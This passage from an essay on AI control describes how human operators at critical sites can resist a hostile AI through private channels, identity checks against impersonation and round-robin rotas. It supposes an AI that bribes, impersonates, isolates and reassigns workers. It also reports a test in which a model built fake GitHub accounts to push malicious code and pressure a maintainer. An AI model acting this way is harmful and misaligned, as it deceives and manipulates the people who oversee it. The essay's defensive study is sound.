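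The workers' demand for wider support was a useful check on their own power, but other things had also changed since 1974. The police opposed intimidation more firmly, and fewer Protestants feared that Britain was about to leave. Phoenix reports in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley* that officials thought the strike failed largely because it had no single, clear aim to unite its supporters. Chokepoint workers could require similar outside support before they extend a refusal, though an AI that controls the news they receive could fake or hide that support.

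### Limits on chokepoint power

Law restricts strikes in essential services because of this danger. The International Labour Organization's supervisory bodies accept limits, and even bans, on strikes that would endanger people's life, safety or health, and they count electricity supply and air traffic control among essential services. The PATCO strike was illegal from the start, because US federal employees may not strike against the government. The controllers Reagan fired also faced a ban on working as federal controllers again, according to EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike*.

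Narrow triggers fit within these limits better than a general right to strike. They let workers refuse a particular action while staying at their posts and keeping the service running. Under the graded response described above, a power worker in 1974 could have paused a dangerous switching order, but he would have had no authority to cut a region's electricity to a third because he objected to its government. If an outside reviewer had asked the UWC which instruction was unsafe, it could not have named one. Legal protection should cover only workers whose refusals fall within the triggers.

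Workers can still break such rules. Lacking the authority to close power stations did not stop the UWC. Narrow triggers may still make misuse harder to organise, because an operator who wants to cut the power for political reasons cannot assume that colleagues will follow if the crew never agreed to stop for that. Under heavy intimidation, as in 1974, narrow triggers would probably not be enough, so the workers also need physical protection.

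Outside review also has problems. The reviewer needs prompt access to evidence that the AI did not prepare. The Ulster strike defeated the Executive in two weeks, so either the workers or the AI would have largely prevailed before a month-long review ended. If the government itself is using the AI to abuse its power, a reviewer who answers to that government cannot act as a check. A site could require two independent reviewers, such as a regulator and a court, to agree before a disputed action goes ahead. That would make the review harder to corrupt, but it would also make a legitimate action more likely to stay blocked, just as a higher threshold among the operators does.

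An AI that knows the triggers can also look for harmful actions that set off none of them. A general clause based on the IAEA's rule would catch some of these by letting workers pause whenever nobody can explain an instruction's purpose. But it would also give a crew with a political grievance an easy excuse to pause, so pauses under it should be short and apply only to the unexplained instruction.

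## Channels between workers that the AI cannot read, cut or imitate

A crew that pauses an action needs to reach another crew quickly and to know who is answering. They therefore need an independent channel that the AI can't read or cut, and on which it can't imitate the people who use it. Ordinary channels often meet one of these requirements and fail another. The clinic telephone in the Gdańsk shipyard kept working because the authorities had overlooked it, but it had no protection against eavesdropping. An encrypted app on a company phone hides messages from outsiders, but whoever manages the phone can delete the app.

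### Stopping the AI from reading messages

European law already gives some workers a right to talk without their employer listening. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose software assigns jobs and sets pay. Article 20 requires governments to make these platforms give workers a way to communicate privately and securely with each other and with their representatives. Governments must also forbid the platforms from accessing or monitoring what the workers say.

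According to the directive's preamble, platform workers have no common workplace where they can get to know each other. Technicians whom an AI directs one at a time through earpieces would be in the same position. Article 20 would not normally help them, though, because a power station or data centre with its own staff isn't a labour platform.

Workers have good reason to want privacy. In Cason and Mui's experiments, rulers who could see the messages used them to choose whom to target. Software can also punish collective action without anyone ordering it to. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory because it marked them down for missing a booked shift even if they were on strike. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) points out that an app can end a worker's income overnight by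 deactivating her account.

Fines for breaking the directive's data protection articles can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to a manual from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026). Those articles ban platforms from monitoring private conversations, so spying on a channel could lead to such a fine. They do not include Article 20, which requires platforms to provide a channel, and each country sets its own penalty for failing to provide one. Workers who lose their jobs for using their rights have better protection, because if they can show facts that suggest retaliation, the platform has to prove that it had another reason.

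Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. Lithuania's changes apply only from January, 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports, and Estonia adopted the minimum that the directive requires after platforms lobbied, according to ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*. In late November eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). So there is almost no experience yet of how well such channels work.

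Article 20 also sets no quality standard. *Implementing Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Ebenhöh, Hampel and colleagues, 2025), a post on a Wolters Kluwer law blog, warns that a platform could appear to comply by providing a channel that is slow, badly organised and hardly advertised. The post describes four possible operators for the channel. The last column below considers what would happen if a hostile AI ran the platform, which the post does not discuss.

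| Operator | In its favour | Against it | If a hostile AI runs the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team inside the company, barred from telling managers what it sees | Practical for the platform | The team is still part of the company, so this may break the ban on access | The AI may already administer the team's accounts |
| An outside company | A contract can forbid it to share information | The platform has to pay for it | The AI could cancel the contract or choose a more obliging supplier |
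| A union or union confederation | Several platform operators were open to the idea | Rival unions may compete for members on the channel | The AI has to get into a separate organisation |
| A dedicated non-profit | Unions and platforms can share the costs, and it has fewer conflicts of interest | Somebody has to set it up and keep funding it | The AI could press the platform to withdraw its share of the money |

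A chokepoint crew should probably choose a union it already trusts to run its channel, or a non-profit whose funding is paid in advance. A team inside the company is the worst choice, because it relies on a rule that the AI may ignore. Article 20 forbids a company to look at the messages but doesn't make it impossible, and a company might not know that its AI was looking at them.

Encryption makes messages much harder to read, but it usually leaves their pattern visible. If an AI orders a technician to disable an alarm, and two minutes later six of her colleagues' phones become active on the site's network, the AI can guess what they are discussing. It learns less from seeing people make contact if everyone sends a short message at a fixed time each day. Encryption also doesn't protect against a phone that copies each message as its owner types it, or a microphone in the control room. For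 their most sensitive conversations, the crew should leave their devices behind and meet in person.

### Keeping a line open

NERC's grid standard COM-001 applies to reliability coordinators, transmission operators, and balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand matched in an area. Each must have an ordinary way for its staff to talk to the others, and must also designate an alternative that doesn't use the same infrastructure. If the everyday telephones run over the company's data network, a second set of telephones on that network doesn't count.

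The operators must test the alternative system at least once every calendar month. If it fails the test, they have two hours to start repairing it or to designate a replacement. If the ordinary system fails for 30 minutes or longer, they have an hour from detecting the failure to notify the organisations they normally reach through it.

Companies that run power plants need only the ordinary system, so a crew at a generating station may have no second line. COM-001 was also written for storms and equipment faults, not for an AI that administers both of the company's systems and could switch them off. The standard also does not make calls private. Control rooms commonly record them, and the recordings can serve as evidence that the company has complied. COM-001 is therefore useful as a model only for keeping a line open. Article 20 deals with reading but does not require a backup.

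No single medium meets all three requirements.

| Medium | Can the AI read it? | Can the AI cut it? | Can the AI imitate people on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld radio | Yes, with a receiver nearby, unless the radios encrypt speech | It needs a transmitter close enough to jam the signal | Yes, with a copied voice |
| Satellite phone | Possibly, through the satellite company's systems | It could get the account suspended, and the phone needs a clear view of the sky | Yes, with a copied voice |
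| Ordinary wired telephone | Yes, if it controls the exchange | Yes, if it controls the exchange | Yes, with a copied voice |
| Direct wire between two rooms | Only with equipment on the wire or in a room | Only with someone to cut the wire | Only with access to the wire or a room |
| Meeting in person | Only with a device or an informer in the room | It can keep people apart through the roster | No |

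Ships have long used sound-powered telephones, which draw all their electricity from the speaker's voice and need no battery, exchange or software. If a direct wire linked a pair of them in two control rooms on the same site, an AI would have nothing to log in to. The crew would still need a satellite phone or something similar to reach another city.

An AI could also cut a channel selectively, letting chat about football through but dropping an important message. Workers can detect this if each of them numbers their messages. A worker who receives numbers 14 and 16 from a colleague, but not 15, knows to ask about the missing one. When the crew next meets, they can also compare the last number each person sent with the last number the others received, in case the AI dropped the most recent messages.

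Crews can remove most of an AI's reason to cut a channel by agreeing in advance to pause critical actions when they lose contact. Suppose two control rooms call each other at the start of every eight-hour shift. If the direct line fails, they try the backup. If that fails too, both rooms pause all critical actions until they make contact, so an AI that cuts both channels also blocks the action it was trying to bring about.

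This rule works only if false alarms are rare. Three shifts a day means 1,095 calls a year. If the direct line fails on 1 call in 200 and the backup independently fails on 1 in 100, both fail on 1 call in 20,000, or about once in 18 years. If both also depend on a battery cabinet that fails on 1 call in 1,000, the crews pause by mistake a little more than once a year. That is still tolerable, but the shared cabinet causes nearly all of the false alarms, which is why COM-001 requires separate infrastructure.

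A check at the start of the shift would miss an outage that began an hour later, so any critical action should also require live contact with the other room just before it goes ahead.

### Proving who is speaking

An AI that can't read or cut a channel may still be able to join it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test that showed how. The models tested included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was deliberately run with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

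The model attacked an open-source software project unrelated to the test. It researched the developers' public profiles, created several accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and submitted a change with malicious code hidden inside, according to The Record. It then used the fake accounts to endorse the change, so that it seemed to have community support, and to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

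The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, AISI reported no evidence of real harm. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and urged caution in interpreting them.

Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a newcomer with no history is not unusual there. A crew of twelve can do better by counting people instead of accounts. If the crew keeps a paper list of members who have all met each other, six new supporters who appear overnight have no votes. The crew can learn just as much from the maintainer, who judged the code itself, so the fake endorsements failed.

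A closed list doesn't protect against someone who imitates a person already on it. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in London, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but was reassured by a video call with the finance chief and several other colleagues, all of them fakes that looked and sounded real. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

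The extra faces helped the fraud work, because a request that several colleagues seem to accept looks normal. According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, and the figures on screen gave orders without really interacting with the employee. A live AI that could answer questions would be harder to catch. The employee checked with head office too late, and a call before the first transfer would have stopped the fraud.

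An account's owner can also willingly let someone else use it. The Platform Work Directive's preamble notes that some delivery workers rent out their accounts to people who can't legally register. A chokepoint worker could likewise lend or sell her phone, or hand it over under threat.

Members of a crew can check each other in several ways, and the crew should use more than one for anything serious.

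- They can hang up and call back on a number that they exchanged in person. This fails if the AI controls the telephone exchange and can answer the call itself.
- They can compare the security codes that encrypted messaging apps display for each pair of users. If they compare them face to face, nobody can secretly sit between the two phones. Twelve people make 66 pairs, which they can get through in one meeting, and a thirteenth member would add twelve more.
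- They can carry printed lists of random words and use each word once. With a thousand possible words, an impostor who hasn't seen the list has one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly. A colleague's birthday or the name of her dog is a poor substitute, because an AI may have years of her messages.
- They can agree on a harmless phrase that means "someone is forcing me to say this".

None of these checks can show whether a colleague is honest. If an AI has bribed her, she will still give the right word in her own voice. The checks do prevent an AI from inventing allies, so it has to win over real ones, which is harder and leaves more people who might talk.

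### A letter signed across two rival companies

In February 2026, some workers who had mostly never met had to solve the problem of proof among themselves. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use, and Anthropic had refused to drop two of its own. The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to join in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

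The letter accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It also argued that the tactic works only while nobody knows where the others stand. This is the problem of common knowledge again. An OpenAI engineer might object if she knew Google's engineers would, but talking privately with one of them would tell her little about the rest.

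Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people had signed by 27 February. The number was over 450 when Engadget published its article, with almost 400 of them from Google. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) put it at nearly 900 by 10 March. The count was public, so anyone considering signing could see how many others already had.

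The organisers worked for neither company. They verified that each signer was a current employee of one of the two, and let signers choose whether to publish their names. About half had chosen to when Engadget counted. The organisers deleted anonymous signers' details within 24 hours and recorded their own verification mistakes.

The organisers probably made the letter more credible by recording the mistakes they found. Some errors are likely among hundreds of signatures from strangers, and readers who know how many were found can better judge how far to trust the total. The organisers' independence also helped, because a Google employee didn't have to trust OpenAI's staff or reveal her identity to them. But everyone had to trust the organisers, and an intruder who got into their records during those 24 hours could have read the names of anonymous signatories.

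Once the details are deleted, nobody can recheck an anonymous signature, and the organisers can't go back to those signers and ask them to do more. Deletion therefore suits a letter better than a refusal, which needs people who can find each other again.

Anonymity protects people much less in a small crew. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so an anonymous signature narrows the search very little. If six members of a crew of twelve sign anonymously, a manager who picks a member at random has an even chance of picking a signer, and an AI that knows them all could guess much more accurately. A crew could instead give sealed statements to somebody outside, such as a union lawyer. The lawyer opens them all at once if at least eight of the twelve sign, and otherwise destroys them unread, so nobody exposes herself for nothing. Sailors who signed in a circle wanted the same protection, but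 they had to sign in view of their shipmates.

The letter did not keep the companies together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would set the same limits as Anthropic. But within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics resigned over the deal. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

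Fortune (2026) reported that Google afterwards agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google's leaders went ahead despite a letter against the deal signed by close to 600 employees. In 2018, employee protests helped push Google out of Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, although Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work. Current and former employees told Fortune that their leverage had declined since then.

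The signers had told each other where they stood but had not promised to do anything if the companies gave in. Refusing to work might not have done much harm either, since their employers could sign a contract without them. A verified channel lets people learn that they agree, but they still need an agreed trigger for action, a pledge to act and posts that others can't easily fill.

### A minimal design for a crew of twelve

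Suppose twelve people run the critical equipment at one site from two control rooms. The costs below are invented but should be roughly the right size. They include everyone's time at $60 an hour and the price of equipment spread over its life.

| Part | Purpose | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A two-hour meeting each month, with devices left outside | Comparing codes and message records, and talking freely | $17,280 |
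| Five minutes a week per person to test the channels | Finding faults before an emergency | $3,120 |
| Twelve phones that the employer doesn't manage, with service | Everyday messages through an encrypted app | $2,760 |
| Two satellite phones | Reaching people outside when local networks fail | $1,840 |
| A direct line between the control rooms | Urgent checks | $500 |
| Four hours a month from an outside keeper | Holding the member list and spare codes, and paying the bills | $2,880 |
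| Total | | $28,380 |

That is about $2,400 per worker, which adds roughly 2% to the cost of their time if each works 2,000 hours a year. It would be a mistake for an employer to economise by cancelling the meetings and keeping the gadgets, though this will be tempting because more than four fifths of the total pays for people's hours. The other channels depend on codes that people exchange in person, and the meeting is the only channel that an AI can't imitate.

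Somebody has to watch the plant while the others meet, so the crew could hold each monthly meeting twice and vary who attends which session, so that everyone regularly sees everyone else. They should set the dates a year ahead, on a calendar that the AI can't edit.

The outside keeper could be a union official or an employee of a non-profit. Her main job is to make sure the channel doesn't depend on the company's systems, and she doesn't need to read any messages. If an AI runs the accounts department that pays for the site's satellite phones, the phones may stop working because of an unpaid bill, so the keeper should pay a year in advance from a separate account. She also keeps a sealed copy of the member list, in case someone alters the one at the site.

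Many control rooms restrict personal phones for safety or security. Workers there would leave their phones in a locker and use the direct line for anything urgent. Crews at other sites could each join through one or two delegates, who would meet in person a few times a year. A single chat with 200 members would be easier to set up, but nobody in it could recognise everyone else.

### Signs that a channel has failed

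A channel can keep working technically after it has stopped protecting anyone. Disuse is the easiest failure to notice. In the weekly test, each member sends a short reply, and the keeper counts the replies. If fewer than ten of the twelve members reply for two weeks in a row, she should telephone or visit the missing people. They may, for example, have drifted to a more convenient chat app that the company introduced and the AI runs, in which case the crew has lost its private channel without an attack.

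The crew should stop using a channel for anything serious as soon as it finds an account that isn't on the paper list, or a member's security code changes and nobody has checked the new one in person. Either could mean that a stranger is in the channel. Most codes change only because somebody bought a new phone, and people who see many harmless warnings will start to ignore them, so checking a new code should be quick.

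The monthly meeting can catch forgeries that looked genuine at the time. Someone reads out the important messages since the last meeting, and each person confirms which ones she sent. A message that nobody remembers writing is evidence of an impostor. The meeting can also reveal messages that were sent but never received, which is evidence that someone is selectively blocking messages.

One person may also come to dominate the conversation. If twelve people contributed equally, each would send about 8% of the messages. If one person sends 40%, the rest of the crew should ask why. She may just be talkative, or the only one who understands the new switchgear. But the AI may have persuaded her or be writing her messages, and identity checks would catch neither because the account is hers. Message share is a crude measure, so it helps to look also at who changes whose mind. If the same person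 always settles the others' doubts by reassuring them, somebody else should chair the next meeting and ask the quiet members to speak first.

### Intruders and rumour

Security managers will object that a channel nobody may monitor is also useful to thieves, saboteurs and foreign spies. A dishonest technician could use it to find out who is on shift or to recruit an accomplice. Managers at sensitive sites monitor staff partly to catch such people, and they would have to give up some of that monitoring.

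The objection is weaker where employees already have private phones, because two people who want to plan a theft can do so at home without any official channel. Honest workers are the most likely to discuss a suspicious instruction on the company's own system, because they have no habit of secrecy. A private channel therefore helps them coordinate more than it helps thieves. This argument doesn't apply as well to a site that bans private phones and searches people at the gate, where a new channel could open a gap in security.

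Some sites might compromise by giving an outside body an encrypted record, which it could open only with a court order and the consent of the crew's representative. Investigators could then use the record to look into a crime. But an AI could steal the record, and workers who know that it exists may say less. For a small crew, it seems better not to record meetings and to keep messages only until the crew has checked them together.

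Rumour is harder to deal with because it can start without an intruder. One worker misreads a gauge, another repeats it as fact, and by evening the whole crew believes the AI has poisoned the cooling water. An AI could also start such a rumour to provoke a refusal that makes the workers look foolish. Ebenhöh and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with Article 20. Platforms must keep fraud, spam and disinformation off a channel they are not allowed to read, so somebody else has to moderate it.

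A crew of twelve can moderate its own channel if it separates warnings from decisions. Anyone may send a warning, which should state what she saw herself and what she heard from others. A warning can start a short pause, but a longer pause requires a member of another crew to check the instruction or read the gauge by hand. Nobody should operate or shut down equipment on the strength of a message alone, even if it includes the right code word. These rules make the channel slower in a real emergency, when the crew has to rely on the shift supervisor's ordinary authority to put the plant in a safe state. They also prevent an impostor on the channel from using the crew to run the plant, although it could still waste half an hour of their time.

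## Rotating people without breaking their ties

A private channel does little for an operator who spends every night shift with the same colleague and the same AI. The AI has months to work on her, and she may come to trust it more than the people she sees at a monthly meeting. Rotating people interrupts relationships like that one. But it can also break the friendships that a crew needs to refuse together, and some rulers have rotated their subordinates to break such ties.

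### Rotation as a defence against bribery

In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in offices prone to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students at the University of Bonn. The journal version is *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004).

One student plays a firm and another plays an official. Each normally earns 36 talers, the experiment's currency. The official can instead choose an option that gives the firm 56, leaves her with 30 and takes 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. Before she decides, the firm can pay a fee of 2 to offer her a bribe of up to 9 talers, and the experimenter triples whatever she accepts. If she accepts, there is a 0.3% chance that both players lose everything they have earned.

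Suppose the firm offers 6 and she accepts. If she does what the firm wants, both end the round with 48, and the other players lose 48 between them. But once she has the money, she could earn 54 by deciding honestly, so the firm has to trust her to return the favour. Trusting her is easier if the two will meet again and the firm can pay her next time.

Abbink compared pairs who stayed together for 30 rounds with students whom the computer matched afresh every round.

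| Average over 30 rounds | Same partner | New match every round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 | −44% |
| Decisions that harmed the other players | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |

Officials rejected bribes about as often in both versions, but those with changing partners were less likely to give the firm what it had paid for. No workplace could change partners so completely, and the experiment didn't measure the downsides of rotation.

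In later experiments, rotation affected officials more consistently than the people bribing them. Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020) found that rotation made officials in both countries less likely to reciprocate bribes, but significantly reduced bribe-giving only among the Germans. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), officials committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation left the share of firms offering bribes unchanged, but fewer officials accepted and fewer harmful decisions followed. A rotating crew should therefore expect the AI to keep making offers.

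The field evidence is much weaker, because people hide bribes. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* reviews the evidence from customs services. In 2002 Moldova's customs service moved 80% of the staff at its Cahul office, and reported that the office then collected more revenue in a week than in the whole previous month. But in Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted when officials moved to other border crossings. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* found that the share of rotated officials in a province had little effect on how vigorously it enforced anti-corruption rules between 1998 and 2013.

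U4 also describes an economic model in which rotation can increase corruption. Clients no longer find it worthwhile to build a relationship with each new official, so a middleman who stays in place does it and sells the connection to many clients.

An AI that gives instructions at every post is in much the same position as that middleman. If an operator moves from the pump room to the switchyard and the same AI instructs her there, it can keep bribing her. Abbink's students couldn't recognise a partner from an earlier round, but the AI would recognise her at once.

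The AI that a worker deals with therefore has to change too. Each shift could start with a fresh instance that has no access to her earlier conversations, while people keep the technical history in a log. This is only a partial fix, because copies of one model may share the same aims and could leave each other hints in the log. A worker may also expect any copy to honour a promise that another copy made. Bühren suggests that strong norms of reciprocity might explain why rotation deterred Chinese bribers less, since people who expect even strangers to return a favour lose less when their partner changes. Switching to another developer's model would be a more complete change, but expensive.

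### Rotation as a ruler's tool

The Ottoman Empire rotated its provincial officials for centuries. *In Different Times* (Barkey, 1996) argues that this helped the state control them. The state owned most of the land, and it gave cavalrymen the income from an estate in return for military service. In three sampled years between 1572 and 1582, an average of 45% of these landholders had to give up their estates and wait three to seven years for new ones. Judges rotated too, and their terms gradually shrank from three years to 18 months by the eighteenth century.

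The Ottomans began rotating landholders partly because there were more candidates than posts. As a result, landholders and peasants seldom knew each other long enough to form an alliance. An official who expected to leave soon also had a reason to take what he could from the peasants, which gave them little cause to rebel alongside him. In France, hereditary nobles and their peasants sometimes rebelled together. Barkey's comparison can't show how much of the difference came from rotation, because state ownership of land also kept Ottoman officials weak.

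Many of the landholders chose rotation because they hoped for a larger estate next time. An AI could likewise separate two friends by offering one of them a better job elsewhere, and neither would feel attacked. Barkey also points out that officials were more obedient when they did not know how long a posting would last, since good behaviour might extend it. A chokepoint worker's term should therefore have a fixed length that nobody can extend as a favour.

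Modern rulers who fear a coup face a similar choice. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) argues that these rulers may rotate officers often to keep them from bonding with their units. They also tend to restrict communication between officers of similar rank, because a conversation about the battlefield could turn into a plot. Both practices make an army worse at fighting. Restricting communication matters as much as rotation, because rotated officers would know people in several units and could otherwise keep in touch with them.

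*Reshuffles or Dismissals* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) covers 402 autocrats who ruled between 1967 and 2020. It counts how many cabinet members each ruler dismissed in a year and how many he moved to other posts.

| Ruler's policy towards his cabinet | His predicted yearly chance of losing office |
|---|---|
| Moves to other posts, from fewest to most | Falls from 12% to 4% |
| Dismissals, from fewest to most | Rises from 6.5% to 23.5% |

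Baturo and Olar suggest that moving people breaks up their power bases while reassuring them that they still have a future in the regime. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire, appointed eight regional commissioners in January 1967, replaced five that August, and kept moving commissioners at least once a year. Baturo and Olar can't prove that reshuffles kept rulers in power. Reshuffles had no significant effect on the number of coup attempts, so the evidence that they work by stopping plots is thin.

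If the same logic applies at a chokepoint, an AI would do better to transfer an objector on full pay than to have her sacked, because her colleagues would see less to protest about. A crew's pledge of mutual defence should therefore cover unwanted transfers as well as dismissals.

### What should move and what should stay

Abbink's rotation separated officials from the people bribing them, while the sultans and Mobutu separated subordinates from their allies. A chokepoint crew needs rotation that keeps its members away from bribers without breaking up allies, so it has to decide on each possible change separately.

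| Part of the job | Change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI instance a worker deals with | Every shift | It can't build a long private relationship with her |
| Shift partner | Every few shifts | Nobody depends on one colleague's judgement |
| Post or control room | Every year or two, within the worker's trade | Others see any odd arrangements, and she has time to learn the equipment |
| Membership of the crew | Only when someone joins or leaves for good | People need time to learn whom they can trust |
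| Monthly meetings and the private channel | Never because of a change of post | The crew can still compare notes |

*Knowledge and Networks* describes a commercial court whose judges change chambers under a fixed rule. Judges ask for advice first within their own chamber, so each move gives them new advisers while they remain members of the same court. The account concerns learning, not resistance to attempts to divide the judges.

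*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups behaved more corruptly than individuals, both when offering and when receiving bribes. Many organisations rely on a second pair of eyes to prevent corruption, and leaving people in permanent pairs would be simpler than rotating them, but two people who always work together can talk each other into corruption.

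### A rota for twelve operators

If 12 operators always work with the same partner, only six of their 66 possible pairs ever share a shift. A round-robin rota, the method sports leagues use to schedule matches, lets all 66 pairs work together after each operator has worked 11 shifts.

The operators draw numbers from 1 to 12. The first three rounds look like this:

| Round | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 1, 2 and 11, 3 and 10, 4 and 9, 5 and 8, 6 and 7 |
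| 2 | 12 and 2, 3 and 1, 4 and 11, 5 and 10, 6 and 9, 7 and 8 |
| 3 | 12 and 3, 4 and 2, 5 and 1, 6 and 11, 7 and 10, 8 and 9 |

Number 12 stays in place, and everyone else moves up by one each round, with 11 going back to 1. Anyone can check the rota by hand. Number 12 meets each colleague in the round with that colleague's number. To find the round in which any other two people meet, a checker adds their numbers and halves the total. If the total is odd, the checker adds 11 before halving, and if the result is above 11, the checker subtracts 11. For example, the numbers of operators 3 and 10 add up to 13. Adding 11 gives 24, halving gives 12, and subtracting 11 gives 1, so they meet in round 1.

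If one pair is on duty at a time and there are three eight-hour shifts a day, each round takes two days and the whole cycle takes 22. Each operator averages 28 hours a week on shift, which leaves time for training and meetings.

The rota eventually puts dishonest operators on shift together. Suppose the AI has won over two of the twelve. If permanent pairs had been drawn by lot, those two would have a 1 in 11 chance of being partners, and they would then share every shift. Under the round robin they are certain to share one shift in 11, and the AI can wait for it. The pair on duty should therefore never be able to approve a critical action by themselves. The rota's main benefit is that each operator regularly hears how the AI treats eleven colleagues instead of one.

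### Who writes the rota

An AI that controls the rota can keep people apart while appearing to rotate them. It could divide the twelve operators into two groups of six and rotate partners only within each group. Each operator would have five different partners, but 36 of the 66 pairs would never share a shift. If two friends were the most likely to refuse together, the AI could keep them apart by putting them in different groups.

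Random pairing makes it harder to spot an AI that is keeping two people apart. If a crew of 12 drew new pairs at random for each of 11 rounds, about 23 of the 66 possible pairs would never have worked together, so the AI could blame chance for a gap it had arranged. Under a published round robin, every pair works together once per cycle, so somebody would have to explain even one missing pair.

The crew can draw the numbers from a hat at a monthly meeting and print the rota for the whole cycle. The AI may supply maintenance dates and the legal limits on working hours, but people assign the names. If somebody is ill, their replacement is the next available person on a list drawn at the same meeting. Both workers sign any swap, and the crew's outside keeper holds a copy of the rota. A manager who wants to move someone gives a written reason that the whole crew can read.

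An AI that runs the doors can disrupt a rotation even if humans formally control it. U4 reports that poor planning of a customs rotation in El Salvador left some staff without the access they needed and caused long delays. An AI could cause the same problems deliberately by not updating a badge, so the shift supervisor needs a way to let people in without the AI.

Keeping the rota secret would not help much. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to criminal groups, who could then tell which officials were working where. A crew should assume that the AI knows who is on duty. The crew can still keep some checks unpredictable, for example by rolling dice at the start of a shift to choose who reads which gauge by hand.

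Human managers can abuse transfers too. Most of the Turkish police officers in one study cited by U4 thought their force applied its rotation policy unfairly. One officer had obtained a false medical report to avoid a transfer he considered political. The World Customs Organization advises that rotation be transparent, free of favouritism and a clearly understood condition of the job. Even an AI that only advises a manager on transfers could exploit any discretion the manager has, which is another reason to follow a published cycle.

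### Lost skill and bad handovers

Frequent rotation leaves people less familiar with their equipment, and people who have just met may misunderstand each other. In 1988 the night crew on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that day workers had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A document recorded the missing valve, but nobody mentioned it at the handover.

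Changing partners creates unfamiliar teams, though it doesn't add handovers, since shifts end anyway. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed major American airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. Where records showed how long the crew had flown together, 73% of the accidents happened on their first day as a team, and 44% on their first flight. The sample was small, and airline crews change so often that first days make up a good part of all flying. In a NASA simulator study from the 1980s, tired crews who had just spent several days flying together made fewer serious errors than rested crews who had not.

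Airlines change crews constantly, and they use standard procedures, set phrases and a briefing before each flight so that pilots know what to expect from colleagues they have never met. Control rooms can use the same methods, and twelve operators who share a rota would soon get to know each other.

The crew can also change partners less often. Suppose a pair makes a serious mistake on 2% of its first shifts together and on 1% of later ones. If partners change after every shift, the crew's rate is 2% during the first cycle, when every pairing is new. If partners stay together for three shifts, the rate falls to about 1.3%, and the full cycle takes 66 days instead of 22. These figures are invented, but three shifts seems a reasonable starting point, because two months is still a short time for an AI to work on an isolated pair. The difference in mistakes between the two schedules should shrink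 in later cycles, once everyone has worked with everyone else.

People should change posts much less often than they change partners, because it might take a year to learn which alarms at a site are usually false and which pump sticks in cold weather. Until she knows these things, an operator has to rely more on the AI, which defeats part of the purpose of moving her. American reactor operators, whose licences cover one plant, could rotate only between crews and duties there. Elsewhere, a worker who changes posts could spend her first two weeks beside the person she is replacing, who then stays in the crew and can answer her questions.

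A site with very few specialists may not be able to rotate them between posts. If only six technicians can do high-voltage switching, they can still change partners and work with fresh AI instances, but moving one of them to the cooling plant would waste her skill and make the other five easier to pressure.

### Signs of a bad rota

Counting moves is a poor way to tell whether a rota is protecting the crew, since the AI that split twelve operators into two groups would move people just as often. The crew should check who has worked with whom and what happened just before each move.

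| Sign | Possible innocent reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two members have never shared a shift after a full cycle | Illness or leave | Whether the same pair missed each other in the previous cycle |
| A worker moves soon after a complaint | She asked to move | Ask her in person, away from the AI |
| Last-minute swaps come just before critical actions | Urgent repairs need particular skills | Who proposed the swap, and whether the repair took place |
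| The same people miss every monthly meeting | Childcare or a second job | Whether the rota put them on duty at those times |
| Workers who approve requests quickly get the best posts | They have more experience | Whether the published rules would have given them those posts |
| One operator always deals with the same AI instance | A long technical job | Who authorised the exception and when it ends |

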